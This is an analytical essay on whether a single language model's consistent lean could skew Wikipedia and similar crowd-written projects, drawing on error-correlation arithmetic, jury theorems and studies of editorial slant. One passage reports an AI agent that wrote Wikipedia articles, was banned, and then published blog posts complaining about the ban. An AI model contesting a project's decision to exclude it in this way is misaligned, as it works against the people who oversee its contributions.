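# Can a single language model bias a knowledge project written by many people?

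## The claim and the checks it says would fail

A collaborative knowledge project is a reference work or body of notes that many people write and check. Wikipedia, an online encyclopedia that volunteers write and correct, is the best known. Another is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts. Such projects rely on contributors with different views to correct one another. Since late 2022, many contributors have also used language models, which are programs that generate text. Some critics fear that one model's tendencies could bias a whole project without anyone noticing.

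In an invented example, a thousand editors, each working on a different article, ask the same model for a source for one sentence. About twenty news outlets would serve equally well for each sentence, but the model suggests one of the same three outlets 700 times. Without the model, the editors would have cited those three 200 times. Each suggested news story exists, supports the sentence, and comes from a reputable outlet, so someone checking any single edit would find nothing to fix. But if the editors accept every suggestion, the three outlets gain 500 citations, and the encyclopedia's coverage shifts toward what they tend to cover and away from what they tend to leave out.

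Editors who reject some suggestions without regard to the outlet reduce the bias but do not remove it. Suppose they accept half of the suggestions and otherwise find their own source. The three favoured outlets then get 350 citations from accepted suggestions and 100 from the editors' own searches, 450 in all. Let *m* be the rate at which the model picks the favoured outlets, *h* the rate at which unaided editors pick them, and *a* the share of suggestions that editors accept. The favoured outlets' excess share of citations is *a*(*m* − *h*), so halving *a* halves the excess. To remove it, editors would have to reject the favoured outlets more often than the rest, and an editor who sees only one suggestion has no reason to do that.

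The model in this example has a lean, meaning that its choices consistently favor one direction. The 500 extra citations are an aggregate skew, a lean across the whole project that people can see only by counting many edits together. The 200 citations the editors would have made anyway are the human baseline.

### How Wikipedia corrects bias

Anyone can edit almost any Wikipedia article, and the software keeps every earlier version, so an editor who dislikes a change can revert it by restoring the older text. If the other editor objects, the two discuss the change on the article's talk page. If they can't agree, either can open a request for comment, which invites uninvolved editors to give their opinions.

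In one of these discussions, in 2024, about 120 editors spent two months debating whether the Anti-Defamation League, an American advocacy group, is a reliable source, and on which subjects. Since 2018, editors have recorded the outcomes of such debates in a public list of frequently disputed sources. They grade outlets from "generally reliable" down to "deprecated", with a blacklist for persistent spam. Editors don't have to use an outlet that has a good grade, and a citation to it must still support the sentence it is attached to.

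All this rests on the neutral point of view rule, which requires articles to represent published views fairly and in proportion to their weight in reliable sources. Applying the rule is slow. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research which found that Wikipedians treat neutrality more as a process than as an end state. Over three years, the article on clean coal technology contained 39 distinct facts, which editors rewrote 142 times. According to a 2008 estimate, 40% of edits go to coordination between editors, such as reaching consensus.

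In Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025), the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman calls these visible quarrels "the magic that enables Wikipedia's reliability". When a partisan makes an edit, a rival tends to challenge it, and they end up with text that both can accept. But this process starts only when somebody sees an edit and objects to it, and nobody has a reason to object to the thousand citations.

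### Where a language model comes in

A language model learns to predict the next word by training on an enormous amount of text, including Wikipedia, and it writes by predicting one word after another. Its wording varies between runs and with the user's request, but everyone who uses a given version uses the same trained program, so the same tendencies can appear wherever people use it.

An editor can have a model draft an article, rewrite a passage, translate an article from another language edition, suggest sources, or advise on whether a draft meets the rules. The editor has much less left to decide after a full draft, which sets the article's sources, emphasis and wording, than after a source suggestion, which supplies one footnote. English Wikipedia has prohibited most drafting and rewriting with models since March 2026.

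Wiki Education, an organisation that brings new editors to Wikipedia, reported in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that its staff found more and more text that showed signs of generative AI through the first half of 2025. A model's advice to editors can also spread bias. When Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested in 2025 that a model could explain to newcomers why reviewers had rejected their drafts, one editor replied that even a low error rate would teach newcomers a skewed version of the rules, which they might then repeat elsewhere.

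### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. The model has a lean. Where several choices are acceptable, it makes some of them consistently more often than others.
2. Many edits share the lean, because many editors use the same model, or models so alike that their errors go the same way.
3. Reviewers judge edits one at a time.
4. The lean survives review: editors do not turn away the edits that carry it more often than other edits.
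5. Human editors alone would have cancelled it. Their own leans point in different directions, so without the model the project would have come out less skewed.

If all five hold, the model skews the project as a whole. Each is a factual question that researchers can check. They can ask a model for a thousand sources and count the outlets, find out how many edits come from the model, compare the acceptance rates of edits with and without the lean, and compare the project with its own past or with the work of unaided editors.

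Ashkinaze and colleagues showed that a model can lean consistently in one direction when judging what counts as neutral. They gave three models Wikipedia edits to label as biased or neutral, from a sample split evenly between the two. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 labelled 83% of the edits biased. Mistral-Medium erred toward neutral, and GPT-4's errors were about balanced. All three models are long out of date, so the result is no guide to how current models lean.

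The same experiment casts doubt on the premise that many edits share one lean. If half the editors had used ChatGPT 3.5 and half Mistral-Medium, some of the errors would have offset one another. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt lowered ChatGPT 3.5's figure from 83% to 59%, so the lean depended partly on the prompt. Political leans may be more uniform across models. Taha Yasseri's *Grokipedia* (2025) cites a study that put 2,500 political questions to each of four leading models and found all four left of centre, with xAI's Grok the closest to neutral.

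Yasseri, a professor of technology and society at Trinity College Dublin, argues that models tend to favour majority views over minority ones, and that their fluent prose produces an "illusion of consensus" in which readers may no longer realise that other views exist. Zuckerman argues that rival editors leave their disagreements visible, while a single model blurs every contributor into one voice. Both were writing about Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes without a crowd of human editors reviewing the text. Their argument extends to Wikipedia only if the premises about review also hold, and Grokipedia can't test those because it lacks such editors. In *Wikipedia at the Crossroads*, a short piece on Wikipedia itself, Yasseri says more cautiously that models "may" push minority viewpoints aside, and he expects good review to limit the damage.

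### The counter-argument

The reply has three premises of its own.

1. Editors differ, both in their views and in how they use a model.
2. Editors choose what to accept. The model proposes, and a person decides whether to publish.
3. Process checks act on the whole article. Talk pages, requests for comment and the neutrality rule look at the balance of the text, whoever wrote the latest sentence.

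On this view, a bias large enough to matter will eventually bother someone, who will deal with it the way editors deal with human bias. Yasseri also provides much of the argument for it. He wants models to assist editors under human supervision, and points out that many language editions already monitor edits by bots and newcomers and could do the same for edits made with AI.

Editors do refuse suggestions. When Wikipedia users tested SIDE, a tool that recommends citations, they were twice as likely to prefer neither of the two references offered as to prefer SIDE's, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*. This is a good reason to think *a* is well below one. But it doesn't show whether users refused the outlets that the tool offered too often, and only those refusals would bring the excess to zero.

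Differences among editors help catch bias only when they affect the editors' choices. Two editors with opposite politics will argue over a source for a claim about immigration, but both will accept a wire report for a football score. A politically diverse group could therefore miss a nonpolitical bias more easily than a partisan bias.

The case for worry is strongest when a model's skew is spread thinly across many articles, because the project's editorial process is less able to catch it there. If a model drafts one long article on a contested subject, editors can challenge its lean on the talk page and under the neutrality rule. No talk page covers the same lean spread over a thousand articles, one footnote in each. The list of disputed sources applies to the whole project, but it grades outlets on reliability, and a reliable outlet can still take up too large a share of the citations.

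The premise about human editors is the weakest of the five, for reasons Yasseri gives. Around 80–90% of English Wikipedia's editors identify as male, most of the older published sources they draw on have male authors, and volunteers tend to have similar motives and often similar politics. He and his colleagues found something similar in Community Notes, whose writers mostly cite centrist or left-leaning outlets. Biases that editors share don't cancel out, just as a model's don't. A model could even reduce a project's bias if *m* were smaller than *h*. Yasseri answers that Wikipedia's bias is at least visible in edit histories and talk pages, where people can contest it.

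### The dispute over Simple Article Summaries

Wikipedia's editors argued about this in June 2025. On 2 June the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the encyclopedia, posted on *Village pump (technical)*, a public Wikipedia discussion board, to announce a trial of "simple summaries". For two weeks, 10% of readers on the mobile site would be able to opt in to summaries of a set of articles, generated by Cohere's language model Aya.

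The first two replies were both "Yuck", and 404 Media fairly called the reaction "overwhelmingly negative" in *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*. Editors feared factual errors, damage to Wikipedia's reputation and more text for volunteers to clean up. They also pointed out that every article already has a summary in its opening section, whose wording can take weeks to negotiate. Most of the objections had little to do with skew across Wikipedia as a whole.

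One editor, Scaledish, made this section's argument well. Scaledish wrote on 4 June that human editors also have problems with reliability and neutrality, but that as a mass "it evens out into a beautiful corpus". The summaries, Scaledish argued, would instead put "one singular editor" at the very top of any given article and leave everyone else with no control over it. These points match the section's two premises, that human editors' biases cancel out and that a single model's lean is shared across articles. Scaledish overstated the lack of control, since the Foundation had described the summaries as "editor moderated", although it had not yet worked out how moderation would operate.

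Other editors saw a different use for the technology. Levivich proposed that a model compare its own summary with the existing one and post the differences on the talk page, where people could accept or reject them. He tried this with the article on the 1880 Republican National Convention. In under a minute, ChatGPT's comparison gave him four possible additions to the short text that Wikipedia had prepared for its front page, including the names of the party factions and the later assassination of the nominee, James Garfield.

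The editor Novem Linguae opposed large suggested edits of this kind, arguing that judging them properly takes as much thought as reading the sources oneself, so they would distract people or go unread. The counter-argument relies on editors choosing what to accept, but that offers little protection if choosing carefully takes more work than the suggestion saves. A tool that posted on every talk page would also tend to make the same kind of suggestion on all of them, as in the example of the thousand citations.

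The Foundation paused the trial on 4 June, less than two days after announcing it, and said that any such feature would need moderation by editors. A spokesperson said afterwards that it still wanted to explore AI summaries in which "humans remain central", according to Neowin's *Wikipedia suffers backlash from human editors over AI summaries, prompting feature pause*. The episode is good evidence of what editors believe about their project, but it can't show whether the summaries would have skewed Wikipedia, because the trial never ran.

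### Sources, topics and viewpoints

"Bias" covers too much to be measurable, so it helps to split skew into three kinds.

**Source skew** means that the project cites some outlets, authors or publishers disproportionately. It is the easiest kind to count, and the thousand citations are an example. It doesn't necessarily change the content of articles, since three outlets may report a flood exactly as twenty others did. But it makes the project depend on a few newsrooms and exposes it to their mistakes.

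**Topic skew** is a tilt in which subjects get an article and how much space each receives. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent, a model set up to act on its own, that wrote Wikipedia articles and later posted blog entries complaining about its ban. In those posts, the agent lists Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight among its articles and writes, "I chose them". Two of those three subjects are methods for making AI models behave as intended. Three articles are too few to show a skew across a project, but they illustrate why topic skew is hard to spot. Each article might be neutral and well sourced even if the selection were tilted. The neutrality rule offers little help with this because it governs how an article treats its subject.

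**Viewpoint skew** is a tilt in the choice of which positions articles present as fact, which they attribute to somebody, and which they omit. It need not involve party politics. The Foundation's sample summary of the dopamine article described the chemical as creating a sense of pleasure. An editor compared the summary with the article and found that the article supported only one of its five sentences. According to the article, popular media portray dopamine as creating pleasure, but current opinion in pharmacology is that it marks things as worth pursuing. The model had replaced the specialists' view with the familiar one. An editor can fix a single error of this kind, but if the model repeated it across thousands of articles, the result would be a viewpoint skew in favour of whatever most people already believe.

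## Why many small errors cancel, and when they do not

When one editor gives a critic a sentence too many and another gives a critic one too few, the errors cancel. How well errors cancel across thousands of edits depends on how correlated they are, and the same formula applies whether or not the editors share a model.

Give every edit a score for how far it departs from balance: positive for a tilt one way, negative for a tilt the other way, zero for none. The project's lean is the average score. Suppose for now that the errors have no overall direction. Let *n* be the number of edits, σ the standard deviation of one edit's error (roughly its typical size), and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two edits. If ρ is zero, the errors are unrelated. If it is one, they all go the same way by the same amount. The variance of the average, which is the square of its standard deviation,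 is

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

Each edit contributes σ² to the variance of the total error, and each ordered pair of different edits contributes ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error. A hundred edits make 9,900 such pairs, so even a weak correlation can add more variance than the edits do separately.

With *n* = 100 and σ = 1, independent errors leave the average with a standard deviation of 0.10. If ρ is 0.3, the variance is (1 + 29.7)/100 = 0.307 and the standard deviation is about 0.55. The hundred edits then cancel one another's errors only about as well as three independent edits would. More editing hardly helps, as the standard deviations for other cases show:

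| Number of edits | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Errors can also be negatively correlated when editors push back against one another, and such errors cancel faster than independent ones. The partisan quarrels that Zuckerman praises work this way.

A model's lean gives the errors a direction. Suppose every edit's error consists of the same lean *B* plus an error of its own. The separate errors shrink in the average as before, but the average of a hundred copies of *B* is still *B*. Scott Page's *Leveraging Diversity*, a set of lecture slides, puts all of this into one expression for the expected squared error of a crowd's average:

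*B*² + Var/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*)Cov

Var is the average variance of the individual errors, and Cov is the average covariance between pairs of them, which is ρσ² in the notation above. Only the middle term shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. Suppose the lean *B* is 0.1 and the separate errors are independent with σ = 1. Averaging a hundred edits leaves noise of 0.1, the same size as the lean. Averaging ten thousand reduces the noise to 0.01, but the lean is still 0.1.

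*B* and ρ partly describe the same thing at different times. Before editors choose a model, nobody knows which way it will lean, so its lean counts as a random error shared by all their edits, which makes their errors correlated (ρ). Once they are using the model, its lean is fixed and counts as bias (*B*).

### Crowds that average and juries that vote

Page's best-known result, the diversity prediction theorem, expresses the same arithmetic in terms of the crowd's error. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, states it as "Collective Error = Average Individual Error − Prediction Diversity", where errors are squared and diversity is the variance of the individual predictions around their average. In Page's example, seven forecasters predicted the first dozen picks in the 2005 draft of American football players. Their average error was 137.3 and their diversity was 102.9, so the crowd's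 error was 34.4, well below the best forecaster's 75.

The theorem shows how a model could make editors more accurate on average and still make the article less accurate. Suppose the published literature warrants giving critics 20% of an article's space, and five editors would give them 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. The average squared error is 50, the diversity is also 50, and the crowd's error is zero. Now all five ask a model and adopt its answer of 25%. The average squared error drops to 25, but the diversity falls to zero, so the crowd's error rises to 25. Real editors argue and compromise instead of averaging percentages, but they too are less able to correct one another if they all start from the same number.

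A post on the forum LessWrong, *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, treats the theorem as a rearrangement of the bias-variance decomposition, a standard identity in statistics. It holds for any set of numbers, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular crowd is wise. Romaniega (2023) objects that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in it. An average individual error of zero guarantees a perfect crowd, but no amount of diversity does, because more widely spread guesses usually have a higher average error. Having editors use a worse model for the sake of variety might therefore not improve the encyclopedia.

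Some editorial decisions, such as whether a source is reliable, are more like votes than averages. The classic result for votes is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters' errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises toward one as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) give the example of 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time. The majority would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They regard this as a sign that something is wrong with the premises, since real electorates are not infallible.

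The weak premise is independence, which keeping voters apart does not guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence, shared concepts and even a hot room can push many votes the same way. Krishna Ladha studied this problem in the early 1990s, beginning with *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (1991). According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, Ladha showed that common causes typically correlate votes even when jurors do not influence each other, and proved versions of the theorem that need much less independence. A thousand Wikipedia editors who have never communicated can therefore make the same mistake if they all ask the same model.

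A majority can still be reliable when votes are correlated. If a common influence moves the share of correct votes between 60% and 90%, the majority is right every time. It goes wrong when the influence pushes that share below half. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) gives an example in which the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, its majority almost certainly matches the ideal interpretation, so its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If the evidence misleads one time in ten, no jury can do better than 90%, whatever its size.

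A model's answer is shared evidence for everyone who asks. Ten more editors who read the same answer add ten interpretations of it, whereas one editor who goes to the library may add new evidence. This reasoning applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether the dopamine summary reflected what pharmacologists think. Choosing which of twenty equally good newspapers to cite has no right answer, so only the averaging formula applies to source skew.

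### Better for each user, worse for all of them

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that they will fail together when conditions change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that the decision-makers can be worse off even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is more accurate than any of them.

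In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the second person on the shared list. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that if the second firm had made its own equally accurate list, and its first choice were not the person already hired, that choice would on average be better than the second person on the shared list. They also assume that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. Under these assumptions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose regardless of what the other does, even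 though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

The theorem proves only that such an algorithm exists. A sufficiently accurate algorithm would benefit both firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds how much a hiring market of this general kind can lose, and concludes that monoculture "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare".

Wikipedia also differs from a hiring market because two editors can cite the same report without competing for it. But as in that market, a trial showing that editors write better individual edits with a model than without one would not show that the encyclopedia improves when everyone uses it. The five editors who all answered 25% were in that position, even though they weren't competing for anything.

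Using models from different companies may not restore the independence, because their errors can be strongly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical of human forecasters. By the variance formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and that more accurate models had more correlated errors. The models in Spiro's test are now old, and forecasting is a different task from editing, but two models from different companies can still count as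 one for this argument.

### What one reviewer sees

Careful reviewers can miss a small bias. In an invented example, a model repeatedly chooses between two equally good sources, A and B, and picks A 55% of the time. It makes 1,000 suggestions, and 50 reviewers check 20 each. A typical reviewer sees A about 11 times, compared with 10 for an unbiased model. Chance alone typically moves that count by about 2.2 either way, so a reviewer can't distinguish one extra A from chance. About 20 of the 50 reviewers will see A no more often than B.

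The reviewers' counts add up to about 550 As in 1,000 suggestions. An unbiased model would average 500, with a standard error of about 16 due to chance. The excess is 3.2 standard errors, and an unbiased model would miss 500 by that much only about once in 600 tries. The excess grows in proportion to the number of suggestions, while the noise grows only with its square root, so a bias too small to detect in 20 suggestions is clear in 1,000. A single reviewer would need to count about 400 suggestions before the excess reached two standard errors.

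Comparing impressions wouldn't help the reviewers much. About three of the 50 will happen to see A in 15 or more of their 20 suggestions, and may complain about it. With an unbiased model, about one would see A that often. The others can look back at their own suggestions and reasonably reply that they see no problem.

All this assumes a human baseline of 500. If unaided editors also chose A 55% of the time, the model would have changed nothing.

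### How much of the lean reaches the project

The lean that a model adds to a project is roughly the product of three numbers:

model's share of contributions × model's lean × fraction of the lean that survives review

Here, "lean" means the difference from the human baseline. In the thousand-citations example, the first number was one because every editor asked the model.

Suppose each choice of A over B counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1. A model that picks A 55% of the time has an average score, or lean, of 0.10. If it supplies 20% of the contributions and 80% of its lean survives review, it adds 0.016 to the average of a project whose editors have no preference. That is eight extra citations of A in every thousand, which few people would consider serious. If the model supplied every contribution and nobody reviewed them, there would be 50 extra citations per thousand.

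This calculation treats the model as fixed, but developers train language models on Wikipedia, so a lean in the encyclopedia can return through the model. Let *L* be the lean at which the project eventually settles and *h* the lean of its human editors. Let *m* now stand for the share of published contributions that come from the model, and assume that its lean survives review in full. Part of that lean, *c*, comes from the model's other training and would exist even if Wikipedia were perfectly balanced. In training, the model also takes on a fraction *a* of Wikipedia's own lean. Its total lean is therefore *c* + *aL*, and the project's is

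*L* = (1 − *m*)*h* + *m*(*c* + *aL*)

Solving for *L* gives

*L* = ((1 − *m*)*h* + *mc*) / (1 − *ma*)

Suppose the editors are unbiased (*h* = 0) and a model supplies a fifth of the contributions (*m* = 0.2). The model has a lean of its own of 0.1 (*c* = 0.1) and takes on most of the encyclopedia's lean (*a* = 0.8). Without the loop, the project's lean would be 0.020. Training the next model on that encyclopedia raises the lean to 0.023, and further rounds bring it to 0.024, so the loop adds about a fifth to a small lean. The loop matters much more when the model writes most of the text. With *m* at 0.8, the lean settles at 0.22, compared with 0.08 without the loop.

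As long as *ma* is below one, the lean settles at a stable level. But *a* could exceed one if a model exaggerates patterns in its training data, for instance if it trains on text that cites A 60% of the time and then suggests A 80% of the time. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports experiments with image classification, visual role-labelling and language modelling in which retraining on a model's own outputs could amplify bias. The loop was often more stable when the model's outputs resembled a random sample from its training data. By contrast, a model that always gives the most likely answer turns a slight majority in the data into a unanimous one.

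Errors can in principle keep growing. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, analyse a similar loop in which people pass errors to one another and get some of their information from AI, which retrains on what circulates. Suppose that in each round people remove 10% of errors, take 20% of their information from AI, and multiply errors by 1.3 through resharing. By their condition, errors then grow without limit unless a filter removes about 64% of the AI's distortion before it spreads. If resharing doesn't multiply errors, they die out even without a filter. An encyclopedia has no share button, so it is probably closer to the stable case than a social network is.

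The speed of retraining matters too. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model people who form beliefs partly from their neighbours and partly from an AI trained on everyone's beliefs. If the AI updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting its training data make beliefs more accurate across a range of plausible societies. Practically none do when it updates too quickly, because it keeps feeding people's existing distortions back to them. They also find that replacing several specialised systems with one general system makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic.

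### Do individual edits reach the models?

The loop requires *a* to be above zero, and some evidence suggests it is. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) traces the effect of 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as fast-food chains. The edits follow Wikipedia's rules but deliberately give one subject more prominence, so they are a fair stand-in for a bias that passes review.

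One test used Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, and 36 of the advocates' passages, each paired with another passage from the same article. For each query, the researchers ranked the passages by how similarly training on the passage and training on the query would change the model. The advocates' passages filled 68% of the top five places on 80 queries about animal welfare, but 52%, about what chance would give, on 90 other queries about the same companies and people.

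In a second test, the researchers further trained a smaller Llama model on 118 of the advocates' passages and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. They then estimated how much worse the model would have predicted the queries without each passage. In all five runs, the ten most influential passages for animal-welfare queries came from the advocates. For the other queries, four to six of the top ten did. The researchers also trained a copy of the small model on the advocates' text alone, and its perplexity on animal-welfare text fell from 11.9 to 8.4. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word.

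This is good evidence that models learn from such edits when trained on a concentrated set of them. It is weaker evidence that models pick up the edits' slant. Text about animal welfare should help a model predict other text about animal welfare, whoever wrote it, and the comparison passages in the second and third tests were about other topics, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the advocates' emphasis from that of the topic. They also measured only prediction, so the tests don't show what a chatbot would tell people.

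Brazilek and colleagues argue, without testing it, that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in the largest models, which train on trillions of words. One of their reasons is that developers give Wikipedia extra weight. Another is that news reports and press releases repeat the same facts, but this also weakens their argument, because the edit matters less if the model would have learned the facts from the news anyway. They disclose that they are affiliated with animal-welfare organisations. Their results make it plausible that *a* is above zero, but don't provide a value for the formula.

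### Where the argument fails

The comparison between 0.10 and 0.55 understates the error that human editors leave, because it assumes their errors are independent. If human errors correlate at 0.2, the middle of the range that Spiro cites, a hundred contributions leave a standard deviation of 0.46. If every contribution came from models whose errors correlate at 0.77, the standard deviation would be 0.88, about twice as large. It would be nine times as large as the figure for independent editors. These correlations come from forecasting, so they can only suggest the scale.

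A model may also share a bias that people already have. Spiro sorted the forecasting questions into five subject areas and compared where the models and the human crowd went wrong. Before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models had learned human biases from human writing, though five data points can't establish this firmly. If the same is true of editing, the model's bias will be close to the human baseline, and the model will add little skew even if it writes a great deal. It could still make an existing bias harder to change, because an editor who might have worked with a colleague who disagreed would instead be using a model that agrees.

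A model can also offset human bias by leaning the other way. If human editors have a lean of 0.1 and the model has a lean of −0.1, with *m* still at 0.2 and *a* at 0.8, the loop formula gives a final project lean of 0.07, so the model has removed more than a quarter of the human bias. Doing this on purpose is hard. In a society with a majority and a minority, Acemoglu and colleagues find that tilting an AI's training data towards the minority improves shared beliefs only when the two groups are moderately separated. With little separation the tilt overcorrects, and with a lot of separation the feedback amplifies the tilt.

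Finally, editors may correct in one direction. If they have heard that the model overuses source A, they can correct for it without having to detect the lean in 20 suggestions. Rejecting 100 of the 550 As and none of the 450 Bs restores the balance, but rejecting 200 As creates a skew towards B. Editors who like A may instead reject mostly Bs, which makes the project lean further towards A than the model did.

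Spiro's data may show people correcting in this way. Before ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd overestimated the chances of technological events by 25 percentage points on average, almost exactly as much as the models later did. Afterwards it underestimated them by 8 points. Spiro suggests that forecasters who knew the technology well may have learned to discount the models' optimism. The earlier period had only 16 technology questions and the later one 8, so the change could also be due to chance.

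## Setting the human baseline: how far editors cancel one another's bias

The argument's fifth premise is that human editors, on their own, would have cancelled one another's biases. Spiro's forecasting data cast some doubt on that. For Wikipedia, the most detailed evidence concerns articles about American politics. The business-school researchers Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu have measured the slant of these articles in a series of studies.

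### Measuring slant by politicians' phrases

Greenstein and Zhu adapted a method that Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro had developed for newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro searched the 2005 record of debates in Congress for phrases that one party used much more than the other, and chose 1,000. Democrats more often said "civil rights", "trade deficit" and "war in Iraq", while Republicans more often said "illegal immigration", "border security" and "economic growth". A text is scored by its mix of these phrases, with a negative score if it sounds more like the Democrats and a positive score if it sounds more like the Republicans.

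Greenstein and Zhu call this score an article's slant, and its distance from zero the article's bias. Two articles with slants of −0.2 and +0.2 therefore have an average slant of zero and an average bias of 0.2.

The method doesn't need anyone to judge what is fair, but its scores are crude. An article with none of the phrases scores zero, which may mean that it is balanced or only that there was nothing to measure. Some phrases are also hard to avoid, such as "civil rights" in an article about the civil rights movement. And zero means equal use of the two parties' language, which Wikipedia's neutrality rule doesn't require, so an article that follows the rule will lean if the reliable sources do.

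### The average moved, but most articles did not

Many Wikipedians apply a software developers' slogan to their encyclopedia: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Greenstein and Zhu (2012) tested it in *Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View*. They collected 70,668 articles on US politics as they stood in January 2011, along with samples of their earlier versions. They could score 28,382 of the articles, because the rest contained none of the phrases used for scoring.

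The average slant was −0.53 in 2002, when there were few political articles, −0.18 in 2003 and −0.07 in 2010. It moved toward zero mainly because people wrote new articles that slanted the other way. Of the 12,902 articles that had a score in both their first and last versions, only 9.2% had switched from one side to the other, and most changed only mildly. Greenstein and Zhu (2012) likewise conclude in *Is Wikipedia Biased?* that neutrality emerged across many topics, but not necessarily within specific articles.

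This kind of cancelling is the relevant one for the argument about language models because it concerns the whole project. It came less from review than from new authors who differed from the earlier ones. If one model drafted most new articles, those articles would share its bias and couldn't balance one another in this way. Human cancelling also does little for someone who reads a single article, because they get that article's slant rather than the average.

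The cancelling was also incomplete. Across the latest versions of the articles, the average slant was −0.09, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the articles' errors had been independent and centred on zero, the average of 28,382 of them would typically have been within 0.002 of zero. The actual average was about fifty times as far from zero, so editors, their sources or both shared a lean that adding articles would not remove.

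The evidence on the number of contributors fits the slogan better. Articles with one standard deviation more contributors had 18% less bias. But among articles with the same number of contributors, those with one standard deviation more revisions had 12% more bias, which may reflect edit wars, in which the same people keep undoing each other's work.

### Wikipedia compared with Britannica

An average of −0.09 is hard to interpret without knowing how another encyclopedia would score. In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, Greenstein and Zhu (2018) compared Wikipedia with Encyclopædia Britannica, whose editors work with selected experts. They used 3,918 pairs of articles on the same political subjects, all from 8 June 2012. Comparing pairs cancels out whatever makes a subject sound partisan.

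| Average per article | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Slant (negative = Democratic) | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Bias | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Partisan phrases | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Length in words | 4,113 | 1,778 |
| Bias per 10,000 words | 0.7 | 1.5 |

Wikipedia had twice Britannica's bias per article but about half its bias per word. Neither comparison is quite fair. Comparing per article makes Britannica look better because its articles are shorter, and short articles are more likely to contain no partisan phrases and so score zero. At least one such phrase appeared in 73% of the Wikipedia articles and 34% of Britannica's. Dividing by length makes Wikipedia look better because the score can't go much beyond 0.6 in either direction, however long an article is.

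The regressions that hold length constant are a better guide. In them, the gap in bias falls from 0.074 to 0.023, so Wikipedia's greater length explains about two-thirds of it. The researchers also had a copy editor check which of the 1,000 phrases had an alternative wording, and the findings held when they used only the 638 that did.

Bias fell slowly with revision, by about 0.01 for each doubling in revisions, and rose by about 0.02 for each doubling in an article's length. At those rates, an article with the average 1,924 revisions would need roughly 9,500 to close the remaining gap of 0.023, and few articles ever receive that many. Greenstein and Zhu conclude that heavily revised articles were about as balanced as Britannica's, but that most articles weren't heavily revised. Revisions weren't assigned at random, so the heavily revised articles may also have differed in other ways, such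 as having better sources to draw on.

The language in both encyclopedias leaned Democratic on average. So part of Wikipedia's lean may come from the scholarship and journalism that any encyclopedia relies on, or from the measure, rather than from its volunteers. To attribute a slant of −0.06 to a model, a researcher would first have to show that the project didn't already have one.

### Editors who argue and editors who leave

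Revision could make an article more moderate because partisan editors tone down what they write, or because they edit less and leave the article to moderates. In *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd* (2021), Greenstein, Gu and Zhu separated these effects by following individual contributors to articles about US politics. Changes in who took part accounted for 80–90% of the moderation, and changes in what individual editors wrote accounted for the rest.

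In the same work, contributors tended to edit articles that slanted against their own views, which brought editors with opposing views together. Encounters with extreme contributors from the other side were an important reason people left or became more moderate. The researchers cautiously advise managers to let the most biased contributors go if more moderate ones can replace them.

If most moderation comes from people leaving, it is a poor defence against a biased model. A partisan who keeps losing arguments may give up, but a biased model keeps affecting the project for as long as anyone uses it. Departures can also narrow the range of views. On Wikipedia, many supporters of fringe theories left after losing the early disputes over the rules, which made the encyclopedia more reliable. But the same process lets a faction get its way by driving out its critics.

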